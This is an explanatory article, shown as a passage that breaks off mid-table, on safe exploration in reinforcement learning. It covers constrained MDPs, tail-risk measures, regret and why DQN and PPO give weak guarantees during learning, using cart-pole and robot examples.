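# Safe exploration in reinforcement learning: limiting risky real-world trials and what this costs in data

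## What is safe exploration, and why can a learning agent not avoid all risk?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns a task by trial and error. It acts, observes what follows and receives a number that scores the result. Safe exploration is the problem of letting the agent try unfamiliar actions while keeping any harm within limits. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) established the term in AI safety and listed safe exploration among the field's practical research problems. A sizeable literature on it already existed, and the paper described it as arguably the most studied problem on its list.

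### Learning by trial and error

One example is a cart on a straight track with a pole hinged on top, which Gymnasium's widely used *Cart Pole* simulates. The state describes the situation at one moment with four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The agent has two actions, pushing the cart left or right, and earns a reward of 1 at every step. An episode, which is one run from start to end, stops when the pole leans more than 12 degrees, when the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or after 500 steps. The simulator then puts the cart back near the middle with the pole almost upright.

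The return is the total reward of an episode, here the number of steps before the run ended. In many tasks later rewards count for less, because the reward at step t is multiplied by γ<sup>t</sup> before it is added, with γ a little below 1. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. "Push towards the side the pole leans" is a policy, and so is a neural network with thousands of adjustable weights. Learning means changing the policy to increase the return.

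At the start, the agent does not know what either push will do. Suppose it has always pushed right when the pole leaned right by five degrees, and those episodes lasted 40 steps on average. Pushing left in that state might do better or worse, and the agent cannot tell which from data on pushing right, however much it collects. If it always repeats its best known action, its average may never rise above 40 steps. To improve, it has to try actions whose results it does not know, which researchers call exploration.

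Amodei and colleagues point out that two common exploration methods, epsilon-greedy and R-max, do not try to avoid dangerous states. An epsilon-greedy agent picks a random action in a small fraction of steps, while R-max treats untried actions as if they were excellent until data show otherwise. Popular methods such as DQN and PPO also learn from trials that ignore danger. Amodei and colleagues add that more sophisticated exploration could be worse, because an agent that follows one bad plan coherently for a long time may do more damage than one that acts at random.

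In a simulator this matters little, because a fallen pole wastes only a fraction of a second of computing. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a physical remote-controlled race car to reach a goal behind an obstacle made of tyres. A bad policy drives the car into the tyres, and in practice someone has to reset it by hand before the next episode. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) notes that a robot arm may suffer irreversible damage if it exceeds its torque limit even once. A wrong dose may also harm a patient irreversibly.

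Engineers can sometimes hard-code safeguards against dangerous exploration. For example, they can program a learning helicopter to climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. This works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them in advance. Amodei and colleagues doubted that anyone could anticipate every failure for an agent that runs a power grid.

### A separate account for harm

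In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019) propose measuring performance and harm separately instead of subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever something bad happens. They argue that nobody can check before training which size of penalty will produce the desired level of safety. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns to accept collisions, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. They also argue that a fixed penalty does nothing to keep the agent within its safety requirements during training, even if the final policy avoids hazards.

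The standard formal version is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which Eitan Altman set out in a book of 1999. "Markov" means that the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state and action. Besides the reward r(s, a), every step carries a cost c(s, a), a non-negative number charged for unsafe events. For a policy π and an episode of T steps, write

J<sub>r</sub>(π) = E[ r(s<sub>0</sub>, a<sub>0</sub>) + … + r(s<sub>T−1</sub>, a<sub>T−1</sub>) ] and J<sub>c</sub>(π) = E[ c(s<sub>0</sub>, a<sub>0</sub>) + … + c(s<sub>T−1</sub>, a<sub>T−1</sub>) ],

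where E stands for the average over all chance in the starting state, the policy and the system. The problem is then

maximise J<sub>r</sub>(π) over all policies π, subject to J<sub>c</sub>(π) ≤ d.

The number d is the safety budget. For the cart, one could mark a stretch at each end of the track as forbidden and assign a cost of 1 to each step the cart spends there. With d = 25, the cart may spend 25 of its 500 steps there on average.

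Because a CMDP limits only the average cost, individual episodes can exceed the limit. Kushwaha and colleagues cite Altman's result that the best policy in a CMDP may have to randomise. Suppose a cautious policy has a return of 100 and a cost of 0, a risky one has a return of 300 and a cost of 50, and the limit d is 25. An agent that chooses between them by coin toss before each episode has an expected return of 200 and an expected cost of exactly 25. If these are the only two policies available, the coin toss is optimal, even though half of all episodes have a cost of twice the limit.

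### Three meanings of "safe"

A learning agent runs a sequence of policies π<sub>1</sub>, π<sub>2</sub>, …, π<sub>N</sub>, one per episode, and the CMDP formula does not specify which of them must stay within the budget. Researchers use "safe" for at least three different requirements.

The mildest requirement is that the final policy be safe, J<sub>c</sub>(π<sub>N</sub>) ≤ d, with no condition on earlier policies. This is enough when all training takes place in a simulator. According to *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), many benchmark studies compare algorithms only on the return and cost of the final policy.

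Safety on average in every episode of learning requires J<sub>c</sub>(π<sub>n</sub>) ≤ d for every episode n, starting with the first. Vignola and colleagues adopt this requirement, which is far harder to meet because the agent must satisfy it even before it knows how the system behaves.

A rule that the agent must never enter a forbidden state applies to each step separately. The cost must stay below its limit at every step with probability one, so safe steps cannot offset an unsafe one. Examples include torque limits on a robot arm, minimum distances between cars and altitude limits for drones.

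The difference between the last two demands depends on the budget. If the cost is 1 for each step in a forbidden state and 0 otherwise, the probability of ever entering such a state is at most the expected number of steps spent there. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) uses this inequality to connect the two kinds of constraint. A budget of d = 0.01 therefore limits the chance of a violation to at most 1% per episode. With d = 25, the inequality gives no information, because a probability can never exceed 1.

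The distinction matters in practice because most methods guarantee only the mildest version of safety or none at all. Wachi and colleagues list eighteen algorithms that learn by acting on the system under an expected-cost constraint. One, DOPE, has a proof of safety during training. Five have a proof that applies only after learning has converged, and the other twelve have no formal safety guarantee. Of the eight listed methods that require safety at every step under a fixed limit, seven have guarantees during training as well.

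### What an average can hide

Tetteh and Fleming (2026) give an example in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*. The cost budget is 25, and out of 100 episodes, 90 have a cost of 0 and 10 have a cost of 100. The mean cost is 10, which is within the budget, although one episode in ten has a cost four times the budget. To show these overruns, they also report the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes, known as the conditional value at risk, which is 100 in this example.

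Trained policies show the same pattern. Tetteh and Fleming tested five standard algorithms on simulated tasks in which a robot navigates among hazards, running each finished policy for 100 episodes. On the one task that all five shared, an algorithm called CPO had a mean cost of 19, under the budget of 25, but its worst tenth of episodes averaged 139. It also performed the task poorly, with a return of 2.9. Three of the others reached returns of about 25, but exceeded the budget even on average, with mean costs between 47 and 52. Across all the tasks, the worst tenth of episodes had costs between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. Exploration was switched off in these tests, so the results probably make the algorithms look safer than they are during training, when behaviour is usually more erratic.

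One response is to change the quantity that the budget limits. *SteinGate* (2026) replaces the expected total cost with the expected value of a function of that total. The designer can choose a function that gives more weight to episodes with very high total cost.

Many theoretical results also average over the episodes of learning. They bound the sum of J<sub>c</sub>(π<sub>n</sub>) − d over all episodes, so an overly cautious policy cancels out a dangerous one. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) observe in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* that an algorithm can score zero on this measure while being unsafe in every second episode. Suppose the expected cost alternates between 0 and 50 with a budget of 25. After 1,000 episodes the differences sum to zero. Counting only the cost above the budget, which the literature calls strong violation, gives 500 × 25 = 12,500. Müller and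 colleagues add that such cancellations happen in practice, because a common family of constrained algorithms oscillates around the budget.

*Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) describes two settings where staying under the cost limit at one time should not cancel out exceeding it at another. Overloads in a power grid cause mechanical and thermal stress that accumulates, and in automated anaesthesia a few severe breaches may do irreversible harm. Strong violation, which counts only the amounts over the limit, is clearly the better measure for such cases. But it is calculated from each policy's expected cost, so an agent that runs the policy with 90 zero-cost episodes and 10 disastrous ones still has a strong violation of zero.

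### Regret and sample efficiency

Two further measures describe how well an agent learns, and people sometimes take them for measures of safety. Sample efficiency is the number of interactions with the real system that a method needs to reach a given performance. Regret is the return lost along the way, compared with the best allowed policy π*:

R(N) = [J<sub>r</sub>(π*) − J<sub>r</sub>(π<sub>1</sub>)] + … + [J<sub>r</sub>(π*) − J<sub>r</sub>(π<sub>N</sub>)].

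If the best policy balances the pole for 500 steps and the agent's first five policies average 20, 100, 300, 500 and 500, its regret is 480 + 400 + 200 = 1,080. Theorists look for sublinear regret, where R(N) grows more slowly than N, so the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. An agent can do better on one of the two measures and worse on the other. For example, an agent that spends ten episodes only gathering information may find a good policy sooner than one that tries to perform well from the start, but lose more return in the process.

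A learning agent can have low regret and still cause a great deal of damage. The regret formula includes rewards but not costs, so a crash affects it only through the lost reward. In the cart example, a run that ends in a fall loses at most 499 points, or about 0.05 points per episode when averaged over 10,000 episodes. The loss is the same whether the cart merely stopped or crashed through a window. Breaking the rules can even lower regret, because a policy that exceeds the cost budget may earn more than the best allowed policy and so add a negative term to the sum.

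In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) therefore require both that R(N) stay small and that J<sub>c</sub>(π<sub>n</sub>) ≤ d in every episode. They reason that an agent may perform poorly while it learns but must not behave unsafely.

Ray and colleagues propose measuring safety regret by the cost rate, which is the total cost of training divided by the total number of steps. It counts every unsafe event and is easy to compare between training runs. But because it is also an average, it hides how the cost varies during training. With 500-step episodes, a steady cost of 25 per episode and a cost that alternates between 0 and 50 both give a rate of 0.05. Ray and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that a very long training run can have a low rate despite high costs early on.

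### Why some prior knowledge is necessary

If the cart is at the end of its track, beside a drop, one motor command moves it back towards the middle and the other sends it over the edge, but the agent has not been told what each command does. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) calls the general form of this situation the "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one action leads to high reward for ever, the other leads to low reward for ever, and the agent cannot tell which is which.

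No method can guarantee safety if the agent has no information about which of two commands will destroy the cart. Suppose the first command is safe and the second destroys the cart in world A, and the reverse is true in world B. Before its first move, the agent has the same data in both worlds, so any method picks the first command with the same probability p in both. The agent therefore destroys the cart with probability 1 − p in world A and p in world B. These probabilities add up to one, so the risk is at least 50% in at least one of the worlds. A better algorithm can change p, but this only moves risk from one world to the other. If the wrong choice loses one unit of reward at each of T steps, the expected regret in the worse world is at least T/2, so it grows at least linearly with T.

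Data on other actions do not help either, unless some assumption connects those actions to the two in question. Without such an assumption, the agent can settle the matter only by running the trial it is meant to avoid.

An agent can avoid risk by refusing to act when inaction is harmless, but it may then learn nothing. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that can either abstain, for a guaranteed reward of 0, or commit, for a reward that is at most 1 and can be arbitrarily low. If every situation is far from anything the agent knows, it has no safe way to find out when committing would earn more than 0, and sublinear regret is impossible.

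Some theories avoid the problem by assuming that every error is recoverable, for instance because the system is reset after each episode. Others compare the agent only with what it could still achieve from its current state. Plaut and colleagues object that an agent in "Hell", where all remaining actions are equally bad, then counts as successful because it has nothing more to lose. Requiring the agent to stay where it can always return to its starting state is more sensible, though Ray and colleagues criticise this rule for excluding good irreversible actions.

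When errors are permanent, the agent needs some knowledge of the system before it starts. Vignola and colleagues call safety without prior knowledge "generally ill-posed", because no policy can count as safe without some assumption about the system.

An agent can start with a known safe policy, typically a slow and cautious one. This gives it something harmless to do at first and to fall back on later. But the agent can learn little from this policy alone about which departures from it are harmless.

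An agent can judge some untried actions safe if it assumes that the dynamics are smooth, meaning that similar actions in similar states have similar results, with a known limit on how fast the results can change. Suppose a push of 1 newton moved a cart 10 centimetres, and each extra newton can add at most 5 centimetres. If the cart starts 12 centimetres from an edge, a push of 1.2 newtons is safe because it moves the cart at most 11 centimetres. A push of 1.5 newtons might move it 12.5 centimetres, so the agent cannot try it yet. The assumption is doubtful where objects collide, because a cart that just touches a barrier moves very differently afterwards from one that just misses it.

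A simulator can also be used to check whether a policy is safe, if the simulator's error can be bounded. If the simulated cart stops 15 centimetres from the edge of the track and the simulator is never wrong by more than 10, the real cart stays on the track. If the simulated cart stops only 8 centimetres from the edge, the real one could run off, so the policy is rejected even though it may well be harmless. Judging a policy by the worst outcome consistent with what is known is called pessimism, and it is common when surrogate models are used to screen whole policies before a real trial.

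The last common source is past data, such as recordings of human operators or of an older controller. Vignola and colleagues used recorded drives to prepare their race car before it learned online. Such data cover only what someone has already done. To draw conclusions about anything else, the agent needs a further assumption, usually smoothness. Without one, it still cannot tell the two unlabelled commands apart.

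An agent can also gain knowledge while it learns. Plaut and colleagues let the agent ask a mentor what to do in unfamiliar situations, and prove that it can approach the mentor's performance while asking less and less often. Their proof also requires the assumption that what the agent learns in one state carries over to similar states.

The methods with the best guarantees combine several of these ingredients. Wendl and colleagues assume smooth dynamics with known constants, a model whose error bounds contain the true dynamics, and a cautious policy that is safe for every version of the system still consistent with the model. They prove that, with a probability the designer chooses in advance, every learning episode stays within the budget. If one of the constants is wrong, the theorem no longer applies, and the agent may be unable to detect the error.

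What the agent knows at the start also limits how much it can learn. The guarantee of near-optimal performance in Vignola and colleagues covers only policies that an unbroken chain of safe policies connects to the ones initially known to be safe. It therefore does not cover the best way to drive the car if the agent can reach it only through policies that crash the car.

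## Why do DQN and PPO promise little about how they perform while learning?

DQN and PPO are model-free methods, which learn from experience without learning to predict what the environment will do. They need neither a known safe policy nor any bound on how the system behaves, so they are easy to apply to new tasks, but they discover a bad action by taking it. *Effective Reinforcement Learning through Evolutionary Surrogate-Assisted Prescription* (Francon, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2020) names two weaknesses for real-world use. Nobody can guarantee how the agent will perform during its real-world trials, and it is hard to tell which of its policies was the best because the agent tests each of them too little. The paper promotes a competing method, but experiments by other groups support both points.

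### How DQN learns

DQN stands for deep Q-network. Researchers at DeepMind made it famous in 2015 by using it to learn Atari video games from the screen image. A neural network estimates a number Q(s, a) for every action a in state s, which is the return to expect if the agent takes a now and the best actions afterwards. The agent stores each step in a replay buffer, a memory that often holds a million steps. To learn, it draws a random batch of stored steps and computes a target for each:

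y = r + γ max<sub>a′</sub> Q(s′, a′),

where r is the reward received, s′ is the next state and the maximum runs over all actions a′ available there. It then adjusts the network's weights to move Q(s, a) towards y. If the step ended the episode, the target is simply r.

Suppose the network's estimate for pushing left is 40, the reward is 1, and the best action in the next state has an estimate of 50. With γ = 0.99, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 50 = 50.5, so the estimate for pushing left rises. A crash lowers the estimates in the same way, but only after it has happened, and often slowly. If the buffer holds a million steps and each batch contains 32, a recorded crash appears in about one of every 31,000 updates.

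DQN explores with an epsilon-greedy rule, taking a random action on a fraction ε of steps and its highest-rated action on the rest. At ε = 0.1, a 200-step episode contains 20 random choices on average, and fewer than one episode in a billion contains none. The cart has only two actions, so about half of the random choices match the highest-rated action. The other half are departures from it, about 10 per episode, and three occur in a row in roughly one episode in forty. Programmers usually start with ε near 1 and lower it during training, so the agent behaves most randomly when it has learned least. Even at ε = 0.01, only 13% of 200-step episodes contain no random choices.

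The maximum in the target also favours overrated actions. Suppose two actions are both worth 10, and each estimate is either 2 too high or 2 too low with equal probability. The larger estimate is 12 in three cases out of four and 8 in the fourth, so it averages 11. With ten such actions it is almost always 12. The excess then enters the targets for earlier states. As Wang, Zhang and Gao note in *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient* (2025), the usual remedy is double Q-learning, in which one set of estimates picks the action and another supplies its value. If the two sets err independently, the average in the example falls back to 10. But the agent may still choose an action that the first set overrates, and estimates tend to be worst for actions it has rarely tried.

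An agent corrects its estimate of an overrated action by trying it, which is harmless in a simulator, but on a real system the correction may require an accident. *For SALE* (Fujimoto, Chang and colleagues, 2023) reports signs of such overestimation in TD7, which also learns Q values but can issue continuous motor commands. During training on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, TD7's returns rose overall but had large dips that coincided with jumps in the estimated values. Restricting the targets to the range of values already seen in the data stabilised the estimates.

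### How PPO learns

PPO (proximal policy optimisation) changes the policy directly. In the robot experiments in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), a neural network outputs the mean of a bell curve for each motor command, and the agent explores by drawing the actual command from that curve. Most draws are close to the mean, but over 200 steps, a single motor has about a 42% chance of receiving at least one command more than three standard deviations from the mean.

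After collecting a batch of experience, PPO estimates how much better or worse each action was than the policy's average behaviour in that state. This difference is the advantage. A second network, the critic, estimates V(s), the return to expect from state s under the current policy. The simplest advantage estimate is

Â = r + γV(s′) − V(s).

PPO usually combines the rewards of several steps before it relies on the critic, but the same principle applies as in a one-step example. If V(s) is 50, the reward is 1, the discount factor is 0.99 and the critic values the next state at 55, the estimated advantage is 1 + 54.45 − 50 = 5.45, and PPO makes the action more likely. If the next state is worth only 45, the true advantage is −4.45, and PPO should have made the action less likely.

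To prevent one batch from changing the policy too much, PPO compares the new probability of each recorded action with the old one. Let ρ = π<sub>new</sub>(a|s) / π<sub>old</sub>(a|s). PPO then maximises the average over the batch of

min( ρ Â, clip(ρ, 1 − κ, 1 + κ) Â ),

where "clip" replaces a value outside the interval by the nearer end of it. A common choice is κ = 0.2. If an action had a probability of 0.5 and an advantage of 2, raising the probability to 0.6 lifts its term from 2 to 2.4. Raising it further to 0.9 adds nothing, so the incentive to go on disappears.

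Clipping improved PPO's scores on seven simulated robot tasks. Schulman and colleagues trained it three times on each task and scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. The average score was 0.82 with the clipping parameter set to 0.2, and −0.39 without clipping. The average without clipping was negative because on one task the agent ended up far worse than the random policy it started with.

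### The improvement bound

PPO simplifies an older method with a theorem behind it. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, proved a lower bound on the return of a new policy:

J(π<sub>new</sub>) ≥ L(π<sub>new</sub>) − C · D<sub>max</sub>, with C = 4γA<sub>max</sub> / (1 − γ)².

Here J is the expected discounted return. L is a prediction of the new policy's return that uses the old policy's advantages and assumes that both policies visit the same states. D<sub>max</sub> is the largest difference between the two policies in any state, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. A<sub>max</sub> is the largest absolute advantage. The last term allows for possible error in L if the new policy visits different states.

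If the new policy equals the old one, the right-hand side equals J(π<sub>old</sub>), so an algorithm that maximises the right-hand side never ends up below its current return. Trust-region methods are known for this monotonic improvement. The trust region is the neighbourhood of the old policy in which the prediction L is reliable.

The proof needs exact advantages and a large constant C. With γ = 0.99 and A<sub>max</sub> = 1, C is 39,600, so an update predicted to improve the return by 1 may have a divergence of at most 0.000025. Schulman and colleagues acknowledged that such steps would be very small. Their practical algorithm, TRPO, replaces the penalty with a fixed limit on the divergence. It also averages the divergence over states instead of taking the maximum, and estimates the advantages from samples.

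The first PPO update on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, had a divergence of about 0.02. With the constant above, the bound would subtract 792 for this update. If the reward is at most 1 per step, the discounted return cannot exceed 100, so the bound guarantees nothing. Wang and colleagues add that the practical version of TRPO always takes the largest step its limit allows, while the theory recommends small ones.

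PPO does not enforce a limit on the probability ratio ρ. Clipping removes the incentive to push ρ further outside the interval, but once ρ has overshot in the rewarded direction, the recorded action no longer influences the update. Nothing then pulls ρ back, and updates for other actions can push it further because they change the same network weights. *Simple Policy Optimization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work in which ρ reached 40 on some tasks, which is enough to raise an action's probability from 2% to 80%.

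Wang and colleagues confirmed on Hopper that standard PPO, which makes ten passes over each batch, consistently exceeded its own limit. With a single pass, it stayed within the limit but learned a worse policy. They attribute PPO's success mainly to better training of the critic. The basic policy gradient method, without clipping, matched or beat PPO on standard tasks once they trained its critic for more steps. The trust-region theorem therefore explains little of why PPO works, and it does not guarantee the result of any particular update.

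A bounded ratio would not be enough either, because it covers only the actions in the batch. Suppose three actions have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the batch contains only the first. An update can leave the first at 0.5 while moving the others to nearly 0.5 and nearly 0. The ratio for the first action is still 1, but the divergence grows without limit as the last probability approaches zero. Xie and colleagues consider this an extreme case, since real batches contain many actions.

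Errors in the estimated advantages are more common. In *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) found that the critic's values on Walker2d, a two-legged robot, were off by about 50%. They also compared the update directions that PPO and TRPO computed from about 2,000 steps of experience with those computed from ten million. The two were only weakly correlated, and sometimes uncorrelated or negatively correlated. Late in training, updates that improved the algorithm's objective often reduced the true return. For PPO, this persisted even with far more data. The agents still improved over the whole run, so these methods can work well on average even when many individual updates make the policy worse.

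### How one small update can ruin a good policy

A small change to a policy network's weights can cause a large drop in return, because the policy acts hundreds of times per episode and each action affects the states that follow. For example, if an update makes a walking robot lean slightly further forward, the next step starts from an unfamiliar posture. The policy may respond poorly to that posture, and the robot may fall a few steps later.

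*Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise* (2023) evaluated a grid of about 40,000 variants of policies trained to imitate demonstrations and found good and bad policies side by side. The variants' weights differed by small multiples of an ordinary training step.

Wang and colleagues give a mathematical reason why a small update to the weights can change the return a lot. In chaotic systems, small differences grow exponentially at a rate λ. If the weights change by a small distance x, they estimate that the possible change in return is proportional to x<sup>α</sup>, where α = −log γ / λ and γ is the discount factor. For γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.1, α is about 0.1, so making the update 10,000 times smaller only reduces the possible change to about 40% of its original size. Most small updates may well do less damage than this.

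In *Moments Matter* (January 2026), Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer measured the effect for PPO on four tasks in the physics simulator Brax. They trained each agent for 60 million steps with 10 random seeds, giving ten runs that differed only in their random numbers. To isolate the effect of one update, they applied many alternative updates to the same policy, each computed from a different random batch. They then ran every updated policy with exploration switched off and recorded its return. If updates were reliable, these returns would be nearly equal.

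| Task | Correlation of critic and return | Spread, PPO | Spread, kurtosis penalty | Spread, skewness penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.49 | 105.51 | 77.07 | 98.23 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.74 | 264.56 | 413.20 | 287.62 |
| Hopper | 0.50 | 234.31 | 57.75 | 142.34 |
| Walker2D | 0.20 | 799.44 | 196.06 | 226.82 |

On Walker2D, the standard deviation of the returns after an update was 799.44, so the choice of batch alone could change the return by many hundreds of points. The critic's values predicted the actual returns poorly on this task. The correlation was only 0.20, so they accounted for about 4% of the variation.

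Jabs and colleagues tried to narrow the spread by replacing the critic with one that predicts a distribution of returns. They lowered the advantage estimate wherever that distribution was lopsided (skewness) or had many extreme values (kurtosis). The kurtosis penalty reduced the spread by about 75% on Hopper and Walker2D and by 27% on Ant, with similar final returns. It increased the spread by 56% on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot.

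Jabs and colleagues attribute the exception to the critic, which tracked returns best on HalfCheetah and so left less to correct. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on four tasks. The standard deviation counts lucky updates as well as harmful ones. Someone training a robot on a fifth task would not know in advance whether the penalty would help or hurt.

### What averaged learning curves hide

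For years, most papers reported only the average return and its variation between runs. *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) proposed separate measures for variability within a run, between runs and between episodes of a finished policy. For each, it measured both the typical spread and the average of the worst cases (the conditional value at risk).

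Two measures track sudden losses during training. One averages the worst changes from one evaluation to the next. The other uses drawdown, the current return minus the highest return so far. Suppose an agent scores 100, 300, 480, 120 and 470 in five successive evaluations. The final score is close to the highest, but the worst change is −360. The drawdown is −360 at the fourth evaluation and −10 at the fifth. Drawdown also reveals a slow decline through many small losses, which the first measure can miss.

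Chan and colleagues applied the measures to PPO and four other algorithms on simulated robots, with 30 runs per task, and to DQN and three of its successors on 60 Atari games. High returns often did not come with high reliability. On the robot tasks, SAC and TD3 had similarly high median returns, but SAC was more reliable during training on every measure. Among the DQN variants, Rainbow had better median returns than IQN but did worse on many of the reliability measures. Such rankings help in choosing an algorithm, but they describe past training runs and do not limit what happens in the next one.

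Fujimoto and colleagues showed in 2023 that the averaging in standard learning curves can hide large drops in performance. They used TD3, which learns Q values as DQN does but for continuous actions. Each evaluation is usually the average of ten episodes, and each point on the curve averages ten successive evaluations from each of ten runs, for a total of 1,000 episodes. If one run's score falls from 3,500 to zero at a single evaluation, the curve dips by only 35 points.

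Fujimoto and colleagues examined single runs of TD3 over the last million of five million training steps, when learning should have settled down. After any given evaluation, there was about a 30% chance that at least one of the next ten, which cover 50,000 training steps, would be at least 50% worse. This figure does not carry over directly to DQN or PPO, but it shows that a smooth published curve is weak evidence that individual runs were stable.

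### Which of the past policies was best?

It is hard for the agent to tell which of its policies so far is best, so it can't reliably keep that one as a safeguard in case performance collapses from one update to the next. DQN normally updates its network during the episode, so a single return reflects many slightly different policies. PPO keeps its policy fixed while it collects a batch, but the batch may contain only a few complete episodes.

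A few episodes are rarely enough to show which of two policies is better. Suppose returns vary from episode to episode with a standard deviation of 100, and one policy is truly better than the other by 20. For the difference to be twice its standard error, each policy has to run for 200 episodes. Choosing the policy with the highest score adds another problem, because the highest of many noisy scores tends to be an overestimate, as it is when DQN takes the maximum of its value estimates. If 100 equally good policies each run for one episode with normally distributed returns, the best score will be about 250 points above the true average.

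Francon and colleagues reported that DQN and PPO were unreliable when compared with their own method on the cart-pole task. Whenever the average return of the last 100 training episodes rose, they saved the most recent policy as the best so far. For example, if an episode with a return of 20 drops out of the average and one with a return of 60 comes in, the average rises by 0.4 and the rule saves the latest policy, even if earlier ones kept the pole up for all 200 steps. Part of the unreliability may therefore come from this rule, and a more careful selection would probably have helped both methods.

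### What checkpoints, cautious updates and smaller steps can do

Fujimoto and colleagues designed TD7 to select policies more carefully. The agent keeps its policy fixed for up to 20 assessment episodes and makes up for the missed updates afterwards. It saves the policy as a checkpoint only if the policy's worst episode beats the previous checkpoint's worst episode. The assessment stops as soon as one episode falls short, so the agent spends little time on poor policies. After five million steps, the average return was higher with checkpoints than without on Walker2d (7,397 against 6,519) and Humanoid (10,281 against 9,521), but slightly lower on HalfCheetah and Ant.

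Assessing policies increases the data needed to learn, especially early on. By default, TD7 assesses each policy for one episode during the first 750,000 steps. When Fujimoto and colleagues allowed up to 50 episodes from the start, the return on HalfCheetah after 300,000 steps was 6,658 instead of 15,031. The default therefore checks policies least when they are worst. Twenty episodes can also miss rare failures, since a policy that crashes in 5% of its episodes has a 36% chance of completing twenty without a crash.

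*Stabilizing Deep Reinforcement Learning with Conservative Updates*, by Tessler, Merlis and Mannor (2019), goes further and makes learning more cautious. TD3 keeps a second, slowly changing copy of its policy, which the critic evaluates. Every 10,000 or 50,000 training steps, depending on the task, Tessler and colleagues ran this copy and a newer policy for ten episodes. They replaced the copy only if a statistical test showed with 80 to 90% confidence that the newer policy was better. Ordinary TD3 often found a perfect policy for balancing a pendulum and then lost it. The test made such losses rare, and single runs varied less on all the tasks.

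The test assumes that returns follow a bell curve, which is doubtful if a policy usually succeeds but occasionally crashes. It also needs a lot of data. A perfect pendulum episode lasts 1,000 steps, so two sets of ten episodes take 20,000 steps, twice as many as the training between tests.

Updates can be made smaller without running extra episodes, by lowering the learning rate or stopping an update early when the policy has changed too much. Xie and colleagues note that PPO often needs such additions to prevent collapse. They also propose replacing clipping with a penalty that grows with the square of ρ − 1. Unlike clipping, this penalty pulls the ratio back when it has moved too far from 1. But an agent that learns in smaller steps needs more data to reach the same performance. Smaller steps also do not correct a wrong advantage estimate, so an agent moving in a harmful direction still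 gets worse, though more slowly.

These remedies make the final policy more dependable and sudden losses less frequent, but none of them screens a new policy before its first real trial. In the methods of Fujimoto and Tessler, the agent learns that a policy is bad by running it, and on a physical robot the assessment episodes are dangerous. Early training also remains a problem, because there is no good policy yet to preserve. Checkpoints and statistical tests compare only returns, so they would accept a policy that earns more reward by driving a cart across a forbidden stretch of track.

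## How far does adding a safety constraint to PPO help?

The most common way to make PPO respect a safety limit is to keep its update rule but add a penalty for unsafe behavior, adjusting the penalty's weight during training until the agent stays within the limit. In benchmarks, this makes final policies much safer. It does less to make training itself safer, because the weight usually increases only after the agent has exceeded the limit.

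### A learned price for cost

The method combines return and cost in one function, called the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J<sub>r</sub>(π) − λ (J<sub>c</sub>(π) − d).

The multiplier λ is never negative. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as a learned penalty for violating the constraint. With a budget of 25 and λ = 2, the cautious policy from the earlier example (return 100, cost 0) scores 150 and the risky one (return 300, cost 50) scores 250. At λ = 5, they score 225 and 175. The cautious policy scores higher once λ exceeds 4.

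Training alternates between two updates. The first is the usual PPO update, but with the combined advantage A<sub>r</sub> − λA<sub>c</sub>, where A<sub>r</sub> is the reward advantage and A<sub>c</sub> comes from a second critic that predicts future cost. If an action has a reward advantage of 3 and a cost advantage of 2, the combined value is 1 at λ = 1, and PPO makes the action more likely. At λ = 2 it is −1, and PPO makes the action less likely. The second update changes the multiplier according to the measured cost:

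λ ← max(0, λ + α (J<sub>c</sub>(π) − d)),

where α is a step size. Overspending raises the price and underspending lowers it.

The designer therefore chooses a budget instead of guessing a penalty. *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants* (2024) compares the two approaches for a controller that must follow demand while keeping temperatures within limits. Violation costs were high with fixed multipliers of 0.1 and 0.2, while learned multipliers led to the fewest and smallest violations.

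### Why violations come first

A small example shows how the multiplier λ lags behind the cost. Suppose each extra unit of cost adds one unit of return, so the correct λ is 1. Each policy update changes the expected cost by 10 × (1 − λ). The cost limit is 25, α is 0.05, and training starts from a cautious policy with an expected cost of 15, and with λ at 0.

| Update | Cost of the new policy | Multiplier afterwards |
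|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 35.0 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 40.0 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 37.5 | 1.88 |
| 5 | 28.8 | 2.06 |
| 6 | 18.1 | 1.72 |
| 7 | 10.9 | 1.02 |
| 8 | 10.8 | 0.30 |
| 9 | 17.7 | 0 |
| 10 | 27.7 | 0.14 |

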